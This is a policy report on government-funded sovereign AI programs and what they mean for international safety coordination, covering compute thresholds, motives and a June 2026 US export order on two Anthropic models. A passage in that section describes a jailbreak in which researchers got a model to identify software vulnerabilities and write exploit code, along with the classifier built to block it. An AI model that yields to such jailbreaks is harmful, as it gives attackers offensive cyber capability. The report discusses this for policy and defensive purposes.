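# National sovereign AI programs and their effect on safety coordination

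## What are sovereign AI programs, and what does safety coordination consist of?

A sovereign AI program is a government-backed effort, with substantial public funding, to build AI computing, models or data at home for stated national interests. The governments of Singapore and Taiwan have funded language models, SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and TAIDE in Taiwan, and France's government has added about 1,500 new AI chips to a public supercomputer near Paris. Most such efforts are driven by concern that AI is concentrated in the United States and China. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), about 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in those two countries, and their companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

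Safety coordination consists of the shared commitments, tests, rules and exchanges of information that developers and states use to try to limit severe harm from AI, such as a system helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control. Much of it developed around a few private companies, most of them American. It is unclear whether it will still work once ministries, national universities and state-funded consortia build models too, and analysts disagree about whether their involvement will strengthen or weaken it.

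Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, traces sovereign AI to the older idea of digital sovereignty, the view that governments should assert control over digital technology because it shapes so much of political and economic life. Sovereign AI can include regulation, but Chavez writes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many governments went further and entered the market as builders. Two related terms are narrower. Data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty concerns where servers are located and who can access them. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) takes this distinction from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

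### What a country can be sovereign over

People in the field call the inputs to AI, together, the "stack". The stack in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) runs from minerals and energy to talent and governance. Three layers are enough to follow most sovereign AI programs: chips and the data centers that house them, models, and data.

For chips, "sovereign" usually means that the machines are in the country, regardless of who owns, runs or designed them. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion AI cloud intended to keep sensitive data inside the emirate, but an American company, Oracle, operates it on chips from another American company, NVIDIA. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 percent of them,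 weighted by investment. The US government could in principle exercise authority over those data centers through their operators.

Most governments have settled on a fairly modest meaning of sovereignty for AI models, and very few insist on having built every part themselves. CNAS describes it as the ability to run, modify and govern a model domestically, without depending on a foreign firm's license terms or API (the connection through which customers send requests to a model on the firm's own machines).

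Data is the layer where a small country may have something nobody else has. The developers of GPT-SW3, a Swedish family of models, trained it partly on a free digital collection of Swedish literature. *Sovereign AI* (2025) gives a strict definition of sovereignty, which for data would mean exclusive domestic control over how people collect, store and use it. A government that publishes a national text collection for anyone to use gives up that control, though it may still achieve its goals.

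Some writers add norms to the list, meaning a country's own regulatory standards, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. Including norms makes following someone else's safety rules a loss of sovereignty, so the claim that sovereign AI leads countries to adopt different rules becomes true more or less by definition. It is better to define the programs by what governments build and pay for, and then examine how they affect the rules.

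### What counts as a program

CNAS does roughly that. It keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, 185 of them by June 2026, and sets out its entry test in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A project has to pass on three counts:

- Material government support, which takes both a document (a law, a contract, a grant agreement) and a contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time.
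- Sovereign intent, meaning an explicit aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset for security, the economy, or culture and language.
- Substantive deployment, with a floor of $2 million in public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, where the budget is public.

Computing projects must also be located in the country or its region. Models may be trained abroad if the public money goes directly to them. The index excludes speeches, press-release "partnerships", corporate products that are sovereign only in name, government contracts for off-the-shelf chatbots, and regulation alone. Where a government hides the budget, CNAS judges by the scale of the hardware or the model, and it admits that this holds secretive governments to a different standard of evidence. The minimum thresholds are deliberately low so that the index includes poorer countries. As a result,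 a model's inclusion indicates almost nothing about how capable it is.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asks why a country wants sovereign AI and at which layers it builds at home or buys abroad. It gives three motives: national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over data and critical systems, less reliance on foreigners) and soft power. It classes Singapore as a soft-power case that mixes American and Chinese technology, and France as a case of technological sovereignty that still buys American chips. CSET calls all such mixtures "partial sovereignty". The framework is good for telling programs apart, but it doesn't help decide whether an announcement counts as a program.

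A looser notion is "AI agency". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, defines it as a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its national interests, and suggests that this is what most governments mean by sovereignty. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, argues that a government should work out where dependence would do the most harm and build there. Singapore wanted better support for languages that commercial models handled badly, so it invested in data and model training but was content to use data centers abroad. Agency is probably the better description of the goal, but it is a poor basis for counting programs, because a reliable contract for a foreign model could provide it as well as a national laboratory.

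None of these analysts thinks full independence is possible. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says even the United States and China cannot achieve it, because the supply chains cross too many borders.

This report covers sovereign AI programs outside the United States and China, as does the CNAS index. It discusses those two countries only as suppliers of chips and models, as rivals whose contest others would like to stay out of, and as the standard of comparison for capability. Many of the others are middle powers, which are states or unions, such as the European Union, that have influence in markets or diplomacy but host no developer of frontier models (the most capable in the world at a given time).

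### Three ways to get a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. Building a model from scratch is the expensive option. Its numbers mean nothing at first, and it learns everything from its developer's own training run, usually over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The cheaper way is to take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further. Developers may continue the original kind of training on more raw text, say a few billion words of Thai. They may also fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They often use several of these methods in sequence. Singapore has tried both routes. Its team trained the first SEA-LION models from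 scratch, with 3 to 7 billion parameters and 980 billion tokens of text, then built the second version on Llama 3 from the American company Meta and the third on Google's Gemma 2.

An adapted model inherits much from its base model, including abilities that the adapting developer never tested for and any safety training the original developer did. Further training can weaken that safety training, sometimes by accident. Responsibility for a sovereign model may therefore be split between, for example, a company in California and a ministry in Asia, and it is not obvious which safety commitments each should have signed.

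Both routes can end in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, run and modify. Governments seeking sovereignty like these models because a foreign company can cut off access to its API but not to a copy on a national server. Chatham House judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on proprietary ones, but warns that some dependence remains. This lack of outside control also creates a safety problem, because nobody can recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous ability in the model after release.

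### Training compute and the two legal thresholds

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models need a way to pick them out before the harm happens. They have settled, for now, on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

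A.X K1 is a South Korean sovereign model that a consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained from scratch. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^24 operations. The same calculation gives roughly 4 × 10^22 operations for the largest of the first SEA-LION models, about one-fiftieth as many.

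The higher of those figures is a fifth of the threshold in the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Releasing the weights openly does not exempt a provider from these duties. They apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, whatever country it is from, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

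The threshold is not absolute. A provider above it can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the legal count also includes computing that the formula leaves out, such as that used for synthetic training data and fine-tuning, so the legal figure for A.X K1 would be somewhat above 2 × 10^24. The Commission treats developers who adapt a base model as providers in their own right only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and very few adaptations come near that.

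California set its compute threshold ten times higher. SB 53, a state law of September 2025 whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts about it on release. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. A publicly funded university with less revenue than that could in theory train a frontier model without having to publish a framework.

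Compute is a rough measure of danger because better methods can produce more capable models with the same number of operations. The Commission must therefore adjust its threshold, and California must review its definitions every year from 2027.

### The instruments of safety coordination

Laws with fines are the exception. Most of the rest is voluntary or diplomatic:

- Company commitments: at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits.
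- The EU code of practice: a voluntary text that developers can sign and follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.
- The network of AI safety institutes: government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and that compare methods with one another.
- The summits: meetings of governments and companies at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, which produce declarations and pledges.
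- The treaties: chiefly the Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, which binds the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Companies sign some of these and states sign others. A government that pays for a model is both the sponsor of a developer and one of the authorities that should be checking it.

### Three claims to test

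The first claim is that sovereign AI programs make countries' AI rules diverge. Tanner and colleagues warn of "AI islands" with incompatible standards, where compliance is harder and developers can choose the laxest regime. They are describing the extreme case in which every country controls its whole AI stack, and they think the danger is greater where governments neglect interoperability. CSET also raises regulatory divergence, but it does not attribute any of its examples (the EU AI Act, China's registration of algorithms and US state laws) to a sovereign model. AI rules differ between countries anyway, so the claim is hard to test. It would be stronger if a government weakened or left a shared rule to protect its own developer, or imposed a national safety test that conflicted with other countries' tests. It would be weaker if governments with their own models adopted common tests, or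 if countries without programs diverged just as much.

Another claim is that the programs add powerful developers who have made no safety commitments. Both parts must be true for the claim to hold. Training compute and test results against frontier models help show whether a developer is powerful, while signed commitments, published safety frameworks and testing before release help show whether it has committed to safety. There is some reason for concern about commitments, since Stanford FSI finds that catastrophic risks which cross borders have not been central to debates on sovereignty. But a state-backed developer that has signed nothing adds little danger if its model is a light adaptation of one that anybody can already download. The best reply is that a model can be dangerous even if better ones exist. A model two years behind the leaders may have abilities for which the leaders once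 thought safeguards necessary, and California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk". A sovereign model with dangerous abilities, from a developer with no safety framework, would confirm the claim.

The programs may give more countries a say in setting standards. Chavez argues that a government with its own model could join negotiations as a developer, with expertise and a direct stake. Tanner and colleagues say only that governments "may perceive" such a benefit, which could explain why they start programs but doesn't show that the programs deliver it. Evidence for the claim would be a country that gained a role in writing a test, standard or treaty because it had built a model. Influence that clearly came from a large market, a good safety institute or hosting a summit would count against it. Countries rich enough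 to train models can usually afford diplomats too, so the useful comparisons are between similar countries with and without a program.

More than one of these claims can be true of the same country. For example, a government that gets to help draft a standard may use that role to ask for an exception for its own model.

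## Why do governments pay for their own models?

Governments mostly give four reasons: security, the economy, language and culture, and fear of losing access to foreign AI. Chatham House, which compares sixteen countries and the European Union with the United States and China, adds better public services and bargaining power with Washington and Beijing. Most governments cite several reasons at once, but the reasons call for different models, and only some are reasons to build a model powerful enough to be dangerous.

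### The four motives

Britain makes the security case in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which commits the country to innovating "at a wartime pace" and treats advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defense. Chatham House thinks a fully British system is unrealistic, and the government's AI plan doesn't depend on one. The plan divides computing power into three tiers: machines the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and machines abroad available through partners. In other countries, the security concern is often legal. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data, even if it is stored abroad. In November 2025, a Canadian government white paper warned that such foreign legal claims threaten the country's control of its data.

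Economic arguments are just as common. Japan's government cites "a sharp decline in the working population", and Vietnam's 2021 strategy aims to rank among the top four countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and applications by 2030. This is the weakest of the four motives for building a model at home, because a Japanese factory that automates with an American model still gets more done with fewer people. A domestic model needs a further justification, such as keeping the profits and engineering skills in the country.

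The third motive is that foreign models handle many languages and cultures badly. AI Singapore, the national program behind SEA-LION, wants language models to better grasp "diverse contexts, languages and cultures". An adapted open-weight model is often enough for that, and Stanford FSI finds that most domestic efforts concentrate on cheaper, multilingual models for markets that the big companies serve poorly. Chatham House points out that the cultural motive can also be less benign, since non-democracies worry about how the political content of foreign models' answers could affect the regime's stability.

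South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, described the fourth motive at a briefing on July 16, 2026. He compared relying on foreign AI to having somebody else guard the front gate, who might take offense, throw it open and leave. *President Lee: "Prepare as if Mythos access will be blocked"* (Seo, 2026, in Korean) quotes him on access to Mythos, the most capable model from the American company Anthropic: "We have to assume it will be blocked, and prepare." Lee was referring to an event a month earlier.

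### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, to a small group of industry partners. On June 9 it released two successors that share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

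Three days later, on a Friday, the company received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control, which is a legal limit on what a company may sell or pass to foreigners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls it the first export control to target specific AI models, and *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

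The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though, and the claim that the Commerce Department's own AI testers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic.

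The company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

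Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, which Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms. The same day, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also limiting a new model to the US. Within two weeks, two leading American developers had kept their newest models from users abroad.

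The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners, and in mid-July Seo described the lifting as only partial.

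Alongside the return, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these promises as a mix of existing practice and new offers, and did not call them conditions for lifting the order.

### Which governments changed their plans

South Korea's plans changed most clearly. On the day of Lee's remark about the gate, his science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a cybersecurity model for the end of 2026. Developers would make it by training existing Korean sovereign models on security data. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) ties the plan directly to the American restrictions. At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential AI council, cited the June order as a reason to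 keep the ability to make frontier models in South Korea. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said similar controls could return at any time.

*South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reported on September 1 that South Korea's budget proposal for 2027 raises AI funding by 67 percent. The science ministry followed a week later with a plan to put 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, into a homegrown model, according to *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (The Korea Herald, 2026).

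The order probably sped up and enlarged a Korean program that was already growing. Korea had started a national competition to build models in 2025, and in June of that year it announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI. When the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained the larger project in October 2026, he dated the turning point to April rather than June. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports him saying that government and industry agreed the competition had entered a completely different phase with the Mythos preview that month. Korea would have had this worry about falling behind even if every Korean had been free to use the model. The order's influence is easiest to see in the cybersecurity model, where the reason, the timing and the choice of subject all fit.

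India reviewed its AI strategy, but there is little record of new money. Within days of the order, the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the strategy, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, which cites The Economic Times. The review might lead to a new program or a bigger version of the IndiaAI Mission, which dates from 2024 and has about 104 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) mentions a $5 billion annual fund, but that was a proposal in a public debate. In August the government reported that it had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, but *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) places that support under the existing program.

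Many governments were already spending on their own models before the June order, so its effect is easy to overstate. European reactions were quick and vocal, and Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) ran under the words "wake-up call" the day after the order, but this reaction was not a commitment to spend. The British and Canadian plans described in Aldane's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* were not effects of the order either, since both governments had announced them before it.

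### Why the order looked like a kill switch

On June 17, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on AI sovereignty for experts from civil society, industry and academia. The resulting Stanford FSI memo explains why shared catastrophic risk plays such a small part in sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies. People in those debates talk about dependence, the extraction of their data and wealth, concentrated markets and subordination to a great power. Large cyberattacks, engineered diseases and out-of-control AI agents seem remote to them, or less pressing than getting access to the technology at all. In poorer countries, the risks people recognize most easily are economic, such as the loss of informal jobs.

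The memo found the same priorities in the response to the order. The incident had drawn attention to dangerous capabilities, but people abroad mostly worried that the United States had a "kill switch" for AI models. This is the judgment of experts at an American-run event five days into the affair, and the memo includes no survey of governments to support it. Later statements by Korean officials fit it well, though. Lee and Ha both spoke about access. Bae spoke about danger, warning that AI can easily find and exploit security holes, but he concluded that Korea needed its own model.

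The design of the order encouraged this reading. It separated users by nationality, regardless of what they wanted the model for, and the letter did not explain the danger. Britain's AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order made no exception for British users. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were then American. However, export-control law governs transfers to foreigners, so the Commerce Department would have produced a nationality rule even if safety was its only concern. A ministry in Seoul or New Delhi could not tell from the order itself whether the motive was safety or national advantage.

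A safety restriction by one state can strengthen the case for rival models. Suppose a government blocks foreign access to a model because it could help attackers break into computer systems. Other governments can then no longer use the model to defend their own systems, and they don't know how long the block will last or whether it will happen again. A domestic model can seem like good insurance, but it needs the same skill that worried the first government. Ministries therefore pay their own developers to train for it, which spreads the skill further. Korea's cybersecurity model follows this pattern, although nobody yet knows how capable it will be. The eighteen-day export controls helped to justify programs that will last for years.

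Such restrictions may sometimes be justified. If the jailbreak had exposed a serious new method of attack, an eighteen-day restriction might have been well worth the political damage. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order improved safety very little, and most of that improvement came from the better classifier, which didn't require cutting off foreigners in particular. Another restriction might provoke less of a reaction if it applied to dangerous uses regardless of the user's nationality, and if allied safety institutes saw the evidence first. Some analysts would go further and guarantee other countries access in return for safety duties.

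The affair led to some safety coordination, mostly inside the United States. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A government could use an agreed scale to explain to its allies why one jailbreak justified a shutdown and another did not. Anthropic hopes this work will become a template for global coordination, but it has promised early access and shared information to only one government.

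Stanford FSI expects that attitudes abroad could change as powerful models spread. If cheap and widely available AI helped someone bring down a power grid or a hospital network, governments that now think mainly about dependence would have their own reason to want shared limits.

### Sovereignty as a product

A more cynical explanation for the spending is that companies market sovereign AI to governments. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips in question, has promoted its recent partnerships in Asia as a way to localize AI and respect national values. It is a partner in Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models and in a Vietnamese research center, and it has made deals in Japan for "homegrown" innovation. OpenAI's program OpenAI for Countries invites governments to build on "democratic AI rails", though Chatham House points out that its first official partner, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation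 of monarchies. The sellers aren't all American. At the July briefing, Bae cited the Korean company Naver's work on an Arabic language model for the Saudi government as an example of cooperation between middle powers.

A skeptic would say that these companies profit whether or not the customer becomes more independent. Korea's new project is evidence for that view. Nam reports that officials expect to spend 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won on NVIDIA chips. The US government also restricts exports of advanced chips, so a country that buys them to guard against losing access to American models could still lose its supply of chips. The political appeal of the word "sovereign" also makes it harder for a finance ministry to ask whether a cheaper contract with two or three foreign suppliers would be enough.

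Governments that pay for their own models can argue that the risk of losing access to foreign ones has proved real. Before June 2026, a minister who warned of this risk could point to chip controls and data laws. Now there is a case in which foreign users lost a leading model within hours, without warning and through no fault of their own. A ban on chip exports stops new purchases but leaves the machines already in the country running, whereas a hosted model can be cut off the same day. The argument is strongest for hardware that a country runs itself, and much weaker for "sovereign" clouds with an American operator, which make up a large part of what vendors offer.

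The risk is real, but that doesn't make a domestic model the right protection against it. The order cut foreigners off from only the two newest models, and anyone content with last year's Claude could keep using it. A national model some way behind the frontier would not have replaced the models they lost. According to Stanford FSI, many programs have not settled which tasks need only "good enough" AI and which need the best available. For the first kind, a modest national model or a downloaded one is decent insurance. For the second, a government has to get close to the frontier itself or have something to bargain with. The memo suggests scarce minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable data, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers find a way around it.

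## Which governments fund models, and what have they built?

About one in three countries now backs some form of sovereign AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries and the European Union, which together account for 90 percent of economic output outside the United States and China. Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. In 2023 the list was mostly wealthy countries in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. Newcomers since then include Ghana, Nepal, Paraguay and Papua New Guinea.

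Most sovereign AI projects do not produce a model. Of the 185 projects that CNAS tracked by June 2026, 59 percent were infrastructure, such as data centers, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers computing time. Another 32 percent were models, and 9 percent were data projects such as national text collections. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it reached 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026. The claim that sovereign programs add powerful developers therefore rests on about 60 model projects, many of which only adapt somebody else's model.

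The projects are also unevenly spread across countries. CNAS found that 40 percent of the countries have a single project, while ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects. India has the most, with 11. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programs for computing, models and data alike. Some sponsors are state or city governments. Bavaria, Tamil Nadu, Odisha, Sarawak and the Korean city of Ulsan all started projects in early 2026, and none of them has its own seat at the AI summits.

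### Where the money is

Sovereign AI funding is concentrated in far fewer countries than sovereign AI projects are. According to CNAS's figures, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent. Other countries have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars each.

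These totals combine announced roadmaps, signals of government intent, signed contracts, budgets approved by parliament and money already spent on running machines. The underlying documents often don't make clear which is which, so CNAS warns against treating the totals as money actually deployed. A country with an ambitious ten-year plan can appear to spend more than one with a working supercomputer. The true ranking of spenders could be quite different, though the gap between the top few and everyone else is probably too wide to be explained by how the money is counted.

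In South Africa, the University of Cape Town is setting up shared computing for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. The project belongs to a wider partnership worth about $78 million, and using that figure in a total of sovereign AI spending would overstate the project almost twentyfold. CNAS lists a British ministry and a Canadian development agency as the project's public funders, so other governments are helping to pay for this sovereign AI project.

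Models cost much less than data centers. Abu Dhabi's AI cloud costs about thirty times as much as India's largest grant to a model developer. A government can therefore become a model builder for very little money. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Votee AI, a private company in Hong Kong, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000. Votee's founder argues that governments don't need the most powerful models, which is true for translation and office work but less true for cyber defense.

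More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and about half involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent in the first months of 2026. This may reflect growing independence or less disclosure, since CNAS can count only partners that are named, and governments have a reason to say less about foreign help when they promote a project as sovereign.

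### The main model programs

The table lists one model for each program. It includes the model's date because several of these developers release new versions often, so the model listed is not always the newest. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the second figure under "Parameters" is the number of active parameters. A dash means there is no firm figure.

| Country | Public sponsor | Developer | Disclosed support | Model and date | Parameters | Starting point | License |
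|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Sarvam AI, a private company | 2.47 billion rupees (about $28 million) | Sarvam-105B-1711, November 2026 | 105 billion (10.3 billion) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, science department | BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay | 9.89 billion rupees (about $112 million) | Param2, February 2026 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | From scratch | Noncommercial |
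| India | IndiaAI Mission | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | – | Chariot-1, November 2026 | – | From scratch | – |
| Japan | Economy and education ministries | National Institute of Informatics | – | LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | 172 billion | From scratch | Open weights, own terms |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Consortium led by SK Telecom | Not disclosed | A.X K1, January 2026 | 519 billion (33 billion) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
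| United Arab Emirates | Government of Abu Dhabi | MBZUAI, a university, and the company G42 | – | K2-Think, September 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen 2.5 (China) | Apache 2.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund | HUMAIN, with China's MiniMax | – | humain-m3, September 2026 | 428 billion (about 23 billion) | MiniMax-M3 (China) | MiniMax Community License, planned |
| Switzerland | Federal universities | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center | Time on a public supercomputer | Apertus, September 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
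| European Union | Digital Europe Programme | OpenEuroLLM, a consortium | €37.4 million, over half from the EU | Project began February 2025 | – | From scratch | Open weights, planned |
| France | Bpifrance, the state investment bank | Mistral AI, a private company | Minority investment | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | From scratch | Apache 2.0 |
| Canada | Federal government | Cohere, a private company | Up to C$240 million for computing | Command A, March 2025 | 111 billion | From scratch | Noncommercial |
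| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | Various companies and research groups | Up to £500 million | No single national model | – | – | – |
| Singapore | National research and media agencies | AI Singapore | S$70 million | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, November 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen3 (China) | Open weights |
| Kazakhstan | National government | Astana Hub, with China's 01.AI | – | AlemLLM, 2025 | 247 billion (22 billion) | Reportedly a proprietary Chinese model | Open weights |
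| Chile and partners | CENIA, a national AI center, and a regional development bank | CENIA | About $550,000 | Latam-GPT, February 2026 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 (United States) | Open weights |

The sums in the "Disclosed support" column are not comparable. Canada's money helps one company pay for computing, Britain's figure covers a unit that backs many ventures, and India's awards combine cash with computing time. Japan is perhaps the hardest to summarize in one row because it spreads computing support across many developers, some of them commercial.

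France is a borderline case because private investors supply most of Mistral's money, and the company would exist without the state's stake. Mistral's role as a supplier to other governments matters at least as much as its French state funding. Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built national models wholly or partly on Mistral's, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, a newsletter by Chavez, who co-wrote the CNAS index.

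Most of these programs have released their models' weights or promised to. Of the 50 model projects that Consensus Drift counted in January 2026, 26 had a permissive license and 11 released weights with conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. Another six had promised open weights. Only three were clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA, an Omani model for internal government use and a Vietnamese pilot for administrative work. So a safety rule that controls access to a developer's servers would not cover most sovereign models.

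### Apertus, a public research model

Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The team published the weights, the training code, the data recipe and intermediate versions of the model. It excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before they opted out.

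A university program like the one behind Apertus has no shareholders and sells nothing, and its researchers get credit for disclosing their work. Outsiders can inspect far more of Apertus than of a commercial model. But a university has no product revenue to pay for constant testing and repair after release.

Apertus performs below the frontier, but it has been useful to the canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland. The canton fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The canton can run such a system on its own machines, which keeps the documents in-house. This is a strong case for a modest sovereign model because the task is narrow, secrecy matters and the work does not require the model to do advanced research.

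### Sarvam, a private company with public computing

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, was one of the first 12 organizations the Indian government chose to build models under the IndiaAI Mission. It trained two models from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, and released them in early 2026. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the smaller model was trained on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion, with all training done in India on computing from the IndiaAI Mission. The larger model covers English and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages.

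It is hard to establish how much of this the public paid for. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's press office, values the support for Sarvam at 2.47 billion rupees in money and computing. But Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar told critics in November that the state had paid the company nothing directly. According to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kumar said that about 20 startups got a 40 percent discount on chips and that the subsidy went to the cloud providers that rent the chips out.

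Other accounts give different percentages. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) describes support for up to 25 percent of a startup's computing costs, through a mix of grants and equity. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person close to the scheme as saying that teams building foundation models (large general-purpose models) get free computing, and that the 40 percent rate is for other work.

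If the 2.47 billion rupees are purely a computing subsidy, the full computing bill was about $28 million at the 100 percent subsidy rate, $70 million at 40 percent and $112 million at 25 percent. At 25 percent, the state was a junior backer of a private model, and would have less standing to tell the company how to test it than if it had paid for all the computing behind a national one.

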